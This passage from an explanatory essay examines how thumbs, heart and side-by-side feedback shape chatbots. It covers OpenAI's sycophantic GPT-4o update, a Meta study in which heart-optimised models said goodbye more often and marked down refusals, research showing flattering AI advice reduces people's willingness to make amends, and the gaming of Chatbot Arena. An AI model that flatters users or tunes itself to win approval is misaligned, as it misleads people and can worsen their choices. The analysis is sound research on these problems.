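2. They trained a preference model on these labels to predict how likely any reply was to get a heart.
3. They had a chatbot write four replies to each prompt, used the scores to select one, and trained the chatbot on it.

A zero doesn't mean that the user disliked the reply. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so many replies that users found useful must have counted as zeros. (That is a share of messages, so it doesn't measure how many users ever click.) The researchers had to add examples with hearts until these made up 10% of the training data.

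Such rare reactions may be a poor measure of what most users think. Suppose 90% of users find a candid reply about the quarrel helpful, but only 1% are moved enough to give it a heart. A flattering reply is helpful to 40% and gets a heart from 5%. The flattering reply then gets five times as many hearts, although fewer than half as many users found it helpful.

Other companies publish less about their methods, but their policies allow them to train on feedback. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on an entire conversation if the user taps thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if that user has opted out of training. X has a similar rule for its chatbot Grok. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years after a tap and may train its models on the feedback, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?* Anthropic's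 *Is my data used for training* sets out similar terms for business customers, whose conversations the company doesn't train on by default.

Google's terms vary by product. *Feedback*, the policy for AI Studio, covers thumbs and side-by-side votes and lets Google use them to develop machine-learning technologies. *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* has a similar provision for the Gemini chatbot. In Gemini Notebook, a research tool, Google doesn't train its foundation models directly on a user's content unless the user gives feedback, according to *What happens when you send feedback*. Workspace accounts are exempt even when the user gives feedback.

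These policies permit training on feedback, but we can't tell from them how much a tap affects any particular model. Users may also misunderstand what they are sharing, since someone who taps to reward one joke may be submitting an hour's conversation about a divorce. Experiments by Treiman and colleagues suggest that people may respond differently when they know they are training an AI.

### The GPT-4o update

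On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, flatter users and agree with them too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

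OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, on 2 May, described the training. OpenAI has a model write practice replies and scores them with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

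Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the thumbs data probably made the model more sycophantic, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

OpenAI's two accounts don't quite match, because the first described thumbs feedback as an established part of how it teaches its models and the second called the thumbs signal an addition. Both could be true if the company had previously used the feedback in some other way, but it didn't explain the difference. It also didn't report what happened when it left out the thumbs signal and kept the other changes. The episode is therefore good evidence that a company can ship a sycophantic model while paying close attention to user feedback, but weaker evidence that the feedback caused the sycophancy.

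Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

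The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its advice is good. Some of the expert testers noticed a problem, probably because they were using a different standard.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the user numbers look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes a broader concern from Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, that "including thumbs up data at all is risky".

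### What a chatbot learns from hearts

Han and colleagues ran the kind of comparison missing from OpenAI's accounts. They trained three versions of a chatbot, changing only the weight they gave to predicted hearts. All three also learned from helpfulness and safety scores based on expert annotators' judgments. The researchers then randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of the three, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

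| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | about 100 | about 110 | about 128 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Training on hearts produced more hearts. The 28% gain with the heavy weight is convincing, with a plausible range of about 19 to 37%, but the gain of nearly 10% with the moderate weight is less certain (p = .034). Han and colleagues calculated these figures as if every prompt came from a different person. One user can send many prompts, so the true margins of error are probably wider.

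The rise in goodbyes was a side effect. Users often give a heart to close a good conversation on a friendly note, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye more often, even though users hadn't asked for shorter conversations. The heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

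Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 16% for the heavy weight. A percentage means little for Bradley–Terry scores, where only differences count. With a difference of 0.25, annotators should prefer the original chatbot's reply about 56% of the time. This loss is modest, but it would affect every conversation.

The preference model was very good at predicting hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave them. But that doesn't make its scores a valid measure of values, or even of accuracy. The model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. It gave high scores to warm, encouraging farewells, and it sometimes marked down appropriate refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request.

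The study's refusals bear most clearly on morality. When someone asks for help with something harmful, the reply that satisfies them may be the opposite of the one most other people would endorse. The researchers tried to remove such examples from the training data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety score to correct the bias.

Otherwise, the study is about satisfaction. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may well ask for moral advice. But Han and colleagues didn't measure whether the heart-trained versions sided with users in quarrels more often.

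### Flattering advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied moral content in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, beginning with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but 11 leading AI models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

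The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum. They read either a flattering reply that endorsed their behaviour or a critical one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or critical chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, everyone rated how right they had been, how willing they were to make amends (by apologising, improving the situation or changing their own behaviour) and how good the reply or chatbot was.

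The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were, on seven-point scales, after flattery than after criticism.

| | First imagined experiment | Second imagined experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

In all three experiments, people rated the flattering advice more highly, even though it left them less willing to make amends. They were also more willing to use the flattering adviser again. Among participants who wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read criticism. Training a chatbot on these quality ratings would teach it to flatter.

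It is less clear how much the ratings reflect a taste for flattery, because nobody received a neutral reply. Flattery may have raised the scores, or criticism may have lowered them. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval, so a neutral comparison would have been hard to create.

The live chat has a further problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the chatbots' instructions. One chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite, whatever the user had done. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had probably behaved well and had good reason to give a low rating to a chatbot that insisted they were wrong.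 The imagined disputes avoid this problem because Reddit users outside the dispute had already judged the behaviour, although they can also be mistaken.

Participants also filled in the survey scales right after getting the advice, and they reported what they intended to do rather than what they did. Someone who follows flattering advice and loses a friend might rate it very differently a month later. A tap on a thumbs-up button has the same weakness, since people usually give it before they know how the advice turned out.

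A friendly tone doesn't explain the effect on moral judgment. The first experiment also compared warm, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones, and the style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. So, in Meta's case, a chatbot that becomes more cheerful when optimized for hearts won't necessarily make its users more self-righteous. The danger is that it endorses what they did, and developers have to measure that separately from tone.

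Many participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the live chat, according to the earlier version, they mentioned objectivity about as often after flattery as after criticism. A user may therefore tap thumbs-up to reward an impartial second opinion but actually reward agreement. Relabelling the button "fair advice" might not help much, because people would still have to recognise when advice about their own behaviour is unfair.

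### Quick votes between two chatbots

A side-by-side vote removes one ambiguity, because the voter sees an alternative. The best-known source of such votes is Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023. A visitor types any prompt, gets replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better reply or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. Its operators fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to produce a public ranking, which AI companies and the press follow closely.

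Visitors get free use of the models, but no reward for voting carefully. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated careless voting by replacing 10% of 55,000 real votes on 64 models with random ones and recalculating the ranking. Of the three models they followed, one stayed in 21st place, one rose from 39th to 34th and one fell from 36th to 41st. Those three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, so their positions rested on relatively few votes. Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless, and the simulation doesn't estimate it.

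Careless votes are also hard to find afterwards, because people who vote carefully can disagree with everyone else too. Zhao and colleagues found this when they asked four computer science students to compare replies to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and judged separate qualities such as reasoning and organisation. Their agreement never exceeded 0.27 and was sometimes below zero, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Zhao and colleagues don't regard such disagreement as just noise, since it can mean that two replies are about equally good. Removing people who disagree with the rest would be even riskier on moral questions, where thoughtful people often disagree.

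Some voters may want to distort the ranking. Zhao and colleagues simulated a developer using 10% of the votes to promote its own model, and each of the three models they tested this way rose at least four places. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that an attacker would need only a few thousand votes to move a chosen model. In a note in that paper, the leaderboard's operators said they were not aware of any actual attempts at the time.

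Companies can also gain from the leaderboard without casting any votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million comparisons and 243 models and found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of a model and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, some would have scored higher by luck, so the best score would exaggerate the model's quality. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

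The operators, now called Arena, rejected much of this. They replied that their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company. They calculated that choosing the best of 50 versions would add only about 11 points to a model's score, and that the advantage would fade as new votes came in. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with an 11-point advantage would win about 51.6% of votes against an equally good model, so if their figures are right, luck matters only when models are nearly tied. They also promised to mark some scores as provisional until more votes arrived. The programmer Simon Willison objected that their first response had skipped the more interesting point that selective publication encourages companies to game the ranking.

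A second dispute is about training models to win votes. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this test has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how people would vote. That is a fair objection to the experiment, but Arena's operators had already encountered a case of the problem. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, they wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on the site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires companies to confirm that the model they release is identical to the one they tested.

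The two sides also disagree about what the votes are for. The operators argued, in comments reported by The Decoder, that it is good if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. Singh and colleagues treat the votes as a measure of general quality, which stops working once companies try to score well on it. The operators have a point when someone is choosing between two holiday plans, since pleasing the user is most of the purpose, but their argument is weaker for the quarrel with the sister, where the more pleasing reply may be the worse advice.

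The research on Chatbot Arena shows how fragile a ranking of overall quality can be, but none of it examined moral questions separately, so it doesn't show whether quick voters favour particular values. To find out, a collector would have to pick out the votes on moral prompts and check what the winning replies recommended.

### The case for casual feedback

Paid annotators have weaknesses too. They follow a company's guidelines, so their ratings partly reflect what its researchers already considered a good reply. Han and colleagues argue that users' goals and values are more varied than such guidelines capture, and that a company can learn about them only from real use. Unlike an annotator, the user knows things such as what the sister is like and whether last month's advice worked, and has to live with the result.

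Feedback on this scale is also good at revealing faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI still considers the thumbs signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The company says that feedback helped make its April release too sycophantic, but feedback may also have helped expose the problem. User feedback was among the evidence OpenAI was monitoring in the two days after the release, when it realised that the new model was too sycophantic.

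Han and colleagues offer some evidence that reactions reflect more than a passing mood. They compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in their second week. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. Similar increases were associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-ups and 7% lower odds for thumbs-downs. These are correlations, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to stay.

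People who return to a chatbot haven't necessarily benefited from it either. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they were more likely to return to the adviser that flattered them. A company could therefore find that its thumbs ratings agree with its number of returning users and still be rewarding bad advice.

Having a stake in the answer helps most when the user is the main person affected. Someone who asks for a gentler explanation of a diagnosis, or a clearer recipe, is well placed to judge the reply. When the user has quarreled with a sister, Rawls would discount the user's verdict because the user stands to gain from it. The sister also has a stake in whether the chatbot recommends an apology, but she isn't in the conversation and can't rate the reply.

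## How can a collector measure and reduce the effect of the format?

A company that trains on thumbs-ups can find out how much the button matters by giving some users a different way to respond. The makers of a moral game can do the same by sending some visitors to a plainer version. Either experiment takes four steps:

1. Decide what the answers should measure: what people do, what they currently think, or what they would think after reflection.
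2. Randomly assign new visitors to versions that differ in one feature.
3. Compare the versions' totals, and how consistently people answer in each.
4. Publish the format and its measured effect with the data.

### Choose the target before looking for bias

If players of a cartoon game approve of a sacrifice more often than readers of plain text, the format has an effect, but which group's answers are wrong depends on what the collector wants to measure. The collector should compare the players' answers with real choices to measure conduct, with a plain survey of a representative sample to measure current opinion, and with informed, reflective answers to measure considered judgments.

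Economists have often tested remedies for hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose for real, without checking the answers against more realistic choices. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues reviewed 56 such tests in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021). Only about half compared the answers with anything more realistic. In the rest, researchers assumed they knew the direction of the bias and counted any shift the other way as an improvement. When a remedy changed nothing, they couldn't tell whether it had failed or there had been no bias to remove.

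A benchmark can also show that a sensible remedy, such as giving people time to think, made their answers less accurate. Haghani and colleagues describe a study that asked people in Africa how much money they would want for taking part in a public hygiene scheme. Those who had time to think asked for less than those who answered at once. Actual participation later showed that both groups had asked for too little, so the group that had time to think was further from the truth.

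### Change one feature and keep the questions

For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that the developers of a moral app could copy. They had 917 paid workers label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, randomly assigning each worker to one of five screen layouts. One layout showed both questions on a single screen. Two others showed them on separate screens, in either order. In the last two, workers answered one question for all their tweets before starting the other. The tweets and definitions were the same in all five.

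The share of hate speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and the share of offensive language labels from 51.6% to 59.0%. The single-screen layout produced the lowest share of both. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout, because it takes the fewest clicks.

They then trained a separate language model on the labels from each layout and tested every model on the combined labels from all five. The single-screen model was the worst at recognising offensive language. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on offensive tweets and its accuracy on inoffensive ones, was 77.2%, compared with 79.2 to 80.2% for the others. Its verdicts also agreed less with those of the other models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the others was 0.68 to 0.75, while their agreement with one another was 0.86 to 0.90.

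The layout changed what a model learned to call offensive, even though layout doesn't look like a moral choice. Kern and colleagues can't say which layout was best, because there is no agreed correct answer for what counts as hate speech. A collector can use the same method to test a game, but can't assume the effect will be the same size, because this task wasn't playful.

A game's makers have an extra problem because players can quit, as many did in *Tracing Tomorrow*. It helps to assign visitors to one of two formats before they see either, count how many start and finish, and analyse the first answer separately, since few people will have left by then. The software should also choose questions at random, because if it bases them on earlier answers, the two groups will soon be answering different questions.

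A collector should compare the overall totals and also estimate the influence of each feature separately in each version. A cartoon might leave the share of players who swerve unchanged but make them care more about the victims' ages, because children are easier to recognise in a picture than in a list.

### How many people the comparison needs

Suppose that about half of people choose an option and the collector wants to detect a five-point difference between two versions. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people needed in each version is

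$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split. The formula doubles this variance because there are two groups. Since the difference is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a ten-point difference requires about 390 people per version, and a two-point difference about 9,800.

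These numbers count people, not answers. If 121 players judge 13 crashes each, the collector has 1,573 answers, but they provide much less information than one answer each from 1,573 people, because each player's answers resemble one another.

A popular app could recruit 3,140 people in an afternoon, so cost is a poor reason not to run the test. The app can also test two features with the same people. If it splits players evenly among four versions, with and without cartoons and with and without a share button, it can measure the effect of each feature using all the players. Testing whether the button has a larger effect when there are cartoons requires more people, about 3,140 in each version to detect a five-point difference between the button's effect with cartoons and without them.

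If the result isn't statistically significant, the collector should still publish the range of plausible values. With 1,570 people per version, the margin of error for the difference between versions is about 3.5 points. An observed rise of one point would therefore be compatible with anything from a 2.5-point fall to a 4.5-point rise, so it wouldn't show that the format has no effect.

### A million answers can be worse than two hundred

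Suppose that a collector wants the 84% from the real version of the mouse experiment, but a game produces the 66% from the imaginary one. With a million players, the standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves a result, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.0005$$

or 0.05 percentage points. The game's answer is extremely precise and 18 points wrong. With 200 unbiased answers, the standard error is

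$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{200}} \approx 0.026$$

or 2.6 points. The small sample will usually land within about five points of the target. In fact, chance would have to be as damaging as it is in a sample of about four people before an unbiased survey did as badly as the game.

Whether the 18 points matter depends on how the collector uses the data. A system that follows the majority would redirect the shock with either figure. A preference model would learn a score difference of about 0.66 instead of 1.66, and so treat the preference as much weaker than it is. If the true figure were 52%, a three-point error could reverse the majority.

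### Reweighting doesn't help if everyone saw the same game

Reweighting by age or country, as the Moral Machine team did with its American players, corrects for who answered but doesn't remove the format's effect on their answers.

Suppose 60% of young people and 80% of old people would choose an option in a plain survey, and a game lowers both figures by ten points. The population is half young and half old, so the right answer is 70%. If 80% of the players are young, the game's raw result is 54%. Weighting the old players' answers to count for half raises the result to 60%. It is still ten points too low because the game lowered both groups' figures.

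Reweighting also wouldn't remove the game's effect if it differed between young and old people. It would only average the two effects across the population. To measure how large the effect is, a collector needs answers from outside the game.

### Careless, joking or torn

Even a correct total can't show why people answered as they did. Suppose 90% of players sincerely favour one of two options, but 20% of players click at random. That option then gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the answers. If instead nobody clicks at random, but 10% of players give the opposite of their real answer as a joke, it gets 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, which is also 82%.

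Asking the same question twice can separate random clickers from jokers. Random clickers contradict themselves half the time, so if they make up 20% of players, 10% of all players will change their answer. Players who make the same joke twice won't change theirs. But repeating the question can't distinguish random clickers from people who are torn between the options, or committed jokers from a sincere minority. To make those distinctions, the collector also needs a question on which serious people agree.

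Boerstler and colleagues included two such questions among the 60 pairs of kidney patients in each session. In these two pairs, one patient would supposedly lose years of life from the transplant. If a participant gave that patient the kidney, the researchers discarded the whole session.

The table shows what a collector would see in four cases, if people with firm views always repeat them and jokers joke every time.

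| What is happening | Favour the option | Change their answer | Fail the easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% click at random | 82% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% reverse their answer as a joke | 82% | 0% | 10% |
| 20% are torn, and the rest favour it 90 to 10 | 82% | 10% | 0% |
| 18% sincerely prefer the other option | 82% | 0% | 0% |

If random clicking causes the changed answers, the collector can correct for it. A 10% rate of change implies that 20% of players click at random. They contribute 10 points of the 82% support for the option, and the other 72 points come from the remaining 80% of players, so support among those players is 90%. If the changes come from torn players instead, the same correction would remove a fifth of the serious participants and overstate support for the option.

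Real players behave in more varied ways. A joker may answer the easy question seriously and be mistaken for a sincere dissenter. If instead every player jokes one time in ten, 18% will change their answer when asked again, more than under random clicking. Somebody who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent unless the software swaps the sides. Somebody who recognises the question may repeat a careless answer to avoid looking careless.

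Sincere people can also change their answers for more than one reason. Keswani and colleagues distinguish response noise, where people waver because two options seem nearly equal, from preference noise, where the weights people give to different features vary. Someone whose weights shift from day to day may reverse a choice that didn't seem close on either day.

The share of people who change their answer when a game repeats a question means little by itself. The collector should also repeat the question in the plain version. If 10% of people change their answer in both versions, the game isn't the cause. Detecting a rise from 10% in the plain version to 15% in the game takes about 680 returning people per version.

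### Asking people whether they were serious

The simplest way to filter out jokes and idle clicking is to ask participants whether they answered seriously. Aust, Diedenhofen and colleagues (2012), in *Seriousness checks are useful to improve data validity in online research*, tried this with 3,490 German voters in the week before the 2009 federal election. At the end of an online survey, participants could choose "I have just clicked through, please throw my data away". Only 112 people, or 3.2%, chose it.

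Participants who were just looking around gave worse answers than the serious ones. Among people who named a party for both elections, 66.7% of the serious participants planned to vote as they had in 2005, compared with 51.5% of the others. People do change parties, but those who were just looking around had no obvious reason to do so more often. They also took about as long over the survey as everyone else, so a filter for fast answers would have missed them.

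Aust and colleagues also compared each group's voting intentions with the election result. Summed over five parties, the 3,378 serious respondents were off by 20.0 points and the 112 others by 29.5. Part of this gap must be due to chance, because smaller samples have larger random errors. Removing the 112 hardly helped because there were so few of them. It raised the predicted share for the Conservatives from 21.9% to 22.1%, but the party won 33.8%. Most of that error probably came from having too few older voters in the sample.

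*The Effect of Seriousness and Device Use on Data Quality* (2019) also concludes that people's own reports of how seriously they answered can help detect careless answers in online attitude surveys, with small to medium effects.

The question takes each player only a few seconds and is worth including, but it only works if people answer truthfully. Paid workers may fear losing their pay if they say no, and people who were joking may say yes as part of the joke. The collector should decide whether to exclude the people who say no before seeing the results. Otherwise the collector could easily try several filters and keep the one that gives the result they like best.

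### An option to treat both sides equally, or not to decide

The equal-treatment experiments showed that some distortions come from a missing button. "Treat both equally" and "I can't decide" need separate buttons, because only the first is a moral view.

Some evidence suggests that uncertain people use an opt-out button. In a study of flood protection that Haghani and colleagues describe, participants who were less sure of their choices chose more randomly and opted out more often. Without the option, some of their random choices would have been recorded as preferences.

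Extra buttons that let players avoid choosing also attract people who would have formed an opinion with a little more thought. A collector can measure this effect by giving the buttons to a random half of the players, and can then ask those who use them which way they lean.

A gentler alternative is to ask people how sure they are. This is useful to know, but discarding or recoding the unsure answers is risky. In *Are we doing more harm than good?*, Chopra and Vossler (2024) applied the common rules for doing so to questions about paying for a public good. The adjustment greatly reduced the amount people seemed willing to pay when the payment was imaginary, as intended, but also when it was real and there was supposedly nothing to correct.

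### Honesty oaths

A collector could also ask players to promise honest answers. The best evidence that this can work comes from *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned money in a sorting task and then reported their income, on which they owed a 35% tax that went to charity. They could keep more money by under-reporting. Some participants saw no oath, and the rest each saw one of 21 oaths.

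Ten of the oaths tested in the preprint *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024) significantly increased the share of tax that people paid. Without an oath, people paid 82.3% of what they owed on average. A general promise to give honest information raised this to 85.0%, and a promise to be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" raised it to 89.7%. A promise made to earn the trust of fellow citizens barely changed it (82.7%). On average, ticking a box worked about as well as retyping the words.

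This suggests that a moral app should ask players to promise something specific, such as choosing what they really think the car should do. But answering a dilemma carelessly is different from lying about income, because a player who hasn't thought about the dilemma has no true answer to conceal, while the participants knew what they had earned. Isabel Thielmann, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion* that the results are hard to generalise even to real tax returns.

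The evidence for oaths is less encouraging in choice surveys. Of the four studies of oaths that Haghani and colleagues found, three detected no change in what people said they would pay. None of the three included real payments for comparison, so there may have been no bias to remove. Chopra and Vossler did include real payments, and found that an oath lowered the amount people would pay when the payment was hypothetical but raised it by over 30% when it was real. If some players think an app is a quiz and others think it will program a car, an oath might push their answers in opposite directions. An oath also reminds people of morality just before a moral question, which could change their answers.

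### Making some choices real

Collectors can attach real consequences to some smaller choices, though not to choices about car crashes. For example, players could decide which of two charities gets a donation, and the collector could carry out one decision in every thousand. Dickinson used a lottery of this kind with the $1 bonuses. It costs far less than carrying out every choice and still gives players some reason to take each one seriously.

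Lotteries can themselves distort choices when people care how they look to others. In *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024) gave 697 people in Bonn a choice between money for themselves and a €350 donation, enough to treat five tuberculosis patients in India and save one life on average. Some made a single choice between the donation and €100. Others made 21 such choices, with amounts from nothing to €200, knowing that the computer would draw one of them at random. Choices were anonymous in half of the sessions, while in the rest participants knew they would have to read their decision aloud to a three-person committee.

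The table shows how many people preferred the donation to €100.

| | Single choice | List with a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 59% | 48% |
| In front of a committee | 63% | 72% |

The list made people look less generous in private and more generous in public. Neither difference is significant alone (p = .065 and .070), but the reversal is (p < .01), and the researchers had predicted it. When they repeated the experiment with university shopping vouchers, which didn't give people a chance to look good, the two methods produced similar results.

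Their explanation is that a list lets people show off at little cost. Someone can refuse €200 in front of the committee, knowing that the computer will probably draw a smaller amount. In private, looking good matters less, and turning down one large sum after another costs a lot of money.

The experiment doesn't compare a lottery with certainty, because in every version the researchers carried out the choices of only one pair per session. Bénabou and colleagues note that earlier comparisons of that kind had mixed results. But their theory does imply a danger for shareable apps. Suppose that choosing the donation costs a person $c$, that they value the good it does at $b$, and that looking generous is worth $m$ to them. If the collector carries out the choice with probability $p$, then choosing the donation is worth

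$$p\,(b - c) + m$$

The expected material loss shrinks with $p$, the probability that the choice is carried out, but the admiration doesn't, because the audience sees the choice either way. Someone who gives up €100 for a donation they value at €40 loses €60 if the choice is certain to count. With a one-in-a-hundred lottery, the expected loss is 60 cents, and a little admiration can make up for it. A collector who uses a lottery should therefore keep the choices private and remove the share button.

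A collector who wants moral judgments should also have players decide only about other people's gains and losses, so that self-interest doesn't affect their answers.

### Telling people what the answers are for

People may answer differently when they know they are training an AI, so a collector should tell everyone, in one plain and true sentence, how the answers will be used. If there are a million players, for example, the sentence shouldn't suggest to each of them that a car will follow their answers alone.

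Economists have also warned people about the bias itself, using a "cheap talk" script that explains that people tend to answer imaginary questions differently from real ones and asks them to answer as if the choice were real. Haghani and colleagues found that this often reduces stated willingness to pay, although the evidence is mixed when researchers compare the answers with real choices. In one study, the script worked only for people who found the task easy. Chopra and Vossler found that in a real-payment setting, the script left the average unchanged but opened a large gap between men and women, which a collector who checked only the average would have missed.

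A warning also reveals which way the researcher expects people to err, but for most moral questions nobody knows which way they do. It seems safer to state the purpose without the warning and, after the last answer, ask players what they thought their answers were for. Chopra and Vossler similarly recommend screening questions, so that researchers apply a remedy only to the people who need it.

### Correcting the game with a smaller sample

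All these remedies try to improve the game's answers. A collector can instead accept that they are biased and measure by how much. A calibration sample is a smaller group of people who play the game and also answer under better conditions, for example after reading the relevant facts and discussing the case. The correction is

$$\text{corrected share} = \text{game share}_{\text{all players}} + \big(\text{considered share} - \text{game share}\big)_{\text{calibration sample}}$$

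Suppose 66% of all players choose an option, and 200 people choose it 65% of the time in the game and 83% of the time after discussion. Adding the 18-point difference to 66% gives a corrected share of 84%.

The collector could also ignore the game and use only the 200 considered answers. Whether the game improves on that depends on its predictive validity. In the invented example with ten people, answers in Game A matched nine out of ten real choices, while answers in Game B matched only five. If both patterns held in a calibration sample of 200, with real choices as the target, using the real choices alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points. Combining them with a huge number of answers from Game A would reduce it to 2.1 points, while combining them with Game B would raise it to about 5 points, because Game B's answers would add noise. This correction doesn't help when a game fails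 to predict individuals' choices, even if the game's total happens to be nearly right.

Transport researchers do something similar when they combine surveys with records of real journeys. According to Haghani and colleagues, the combined models often predict better than models based on hypothetical choices alone. They also say that surveys tend to measure trade-offs between features, such as time against comfort, fairly accurately, but are less reliable for totals such as market shares. If the same is true of moral choices, a game might measure how people weigh age against the number of lives better than it measures how many people would swerve, but this would need to be tested.

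Calibration is most useful when there are too many questions for the small sample to answer. The collector can then estimate the correction on some questions and apply it to others, but this works only if the format affects them in the same way. The experiments with mice and meals show that this assumption can fail badly. To test it, the collector can estimate the correction without some of the questions the calibration sample answered, then check whether it brings the game's results on those questions closer to the sample's considered answers. If it doesn't, the collector shouldn't use it on questions the sample never saw.

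The collector also has to decide whom to invite. Inviting only players corrects for the format but not for who chose to play, so the collector would still have to reweight the sample. Inviting a random sample of the public corrects for both but costs more. In either case, participants should give their final answers in private to limit conformity.

### Publishing the format with the data

A dataset that contains only questions and answers leaves out most of what this procedure measures. Kern and colleagues call for better documentation of how researchers collect labels. They suggest that poor records may explain why other teams had trouble recreating two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even though those labels only identify what is in a picture.

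The record of a moral game should include screenshots of every screen, the exact wording and order of the options, and what players knew about the purpose, the stakes and the audience. It should also include how many people started and finished, which answers the collector excluded, and when the collector chose the exclusion rule. The estimated effect of the format should appear next to the headline result, with its margin of error and the target it refers to.

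Each answer also needs a label for the version of the game that produced it. Developers change wording, add scenarios and move buttons while a game is running. The Moral Machine's designers, for example, added new crashes. If the share of players choosing an option falls from 60% to 55% in the week that a new results page appears, a version label lets a later researcher notice the timing and test whether the page caused the drop, instead of reporting that the public has changed its mind.
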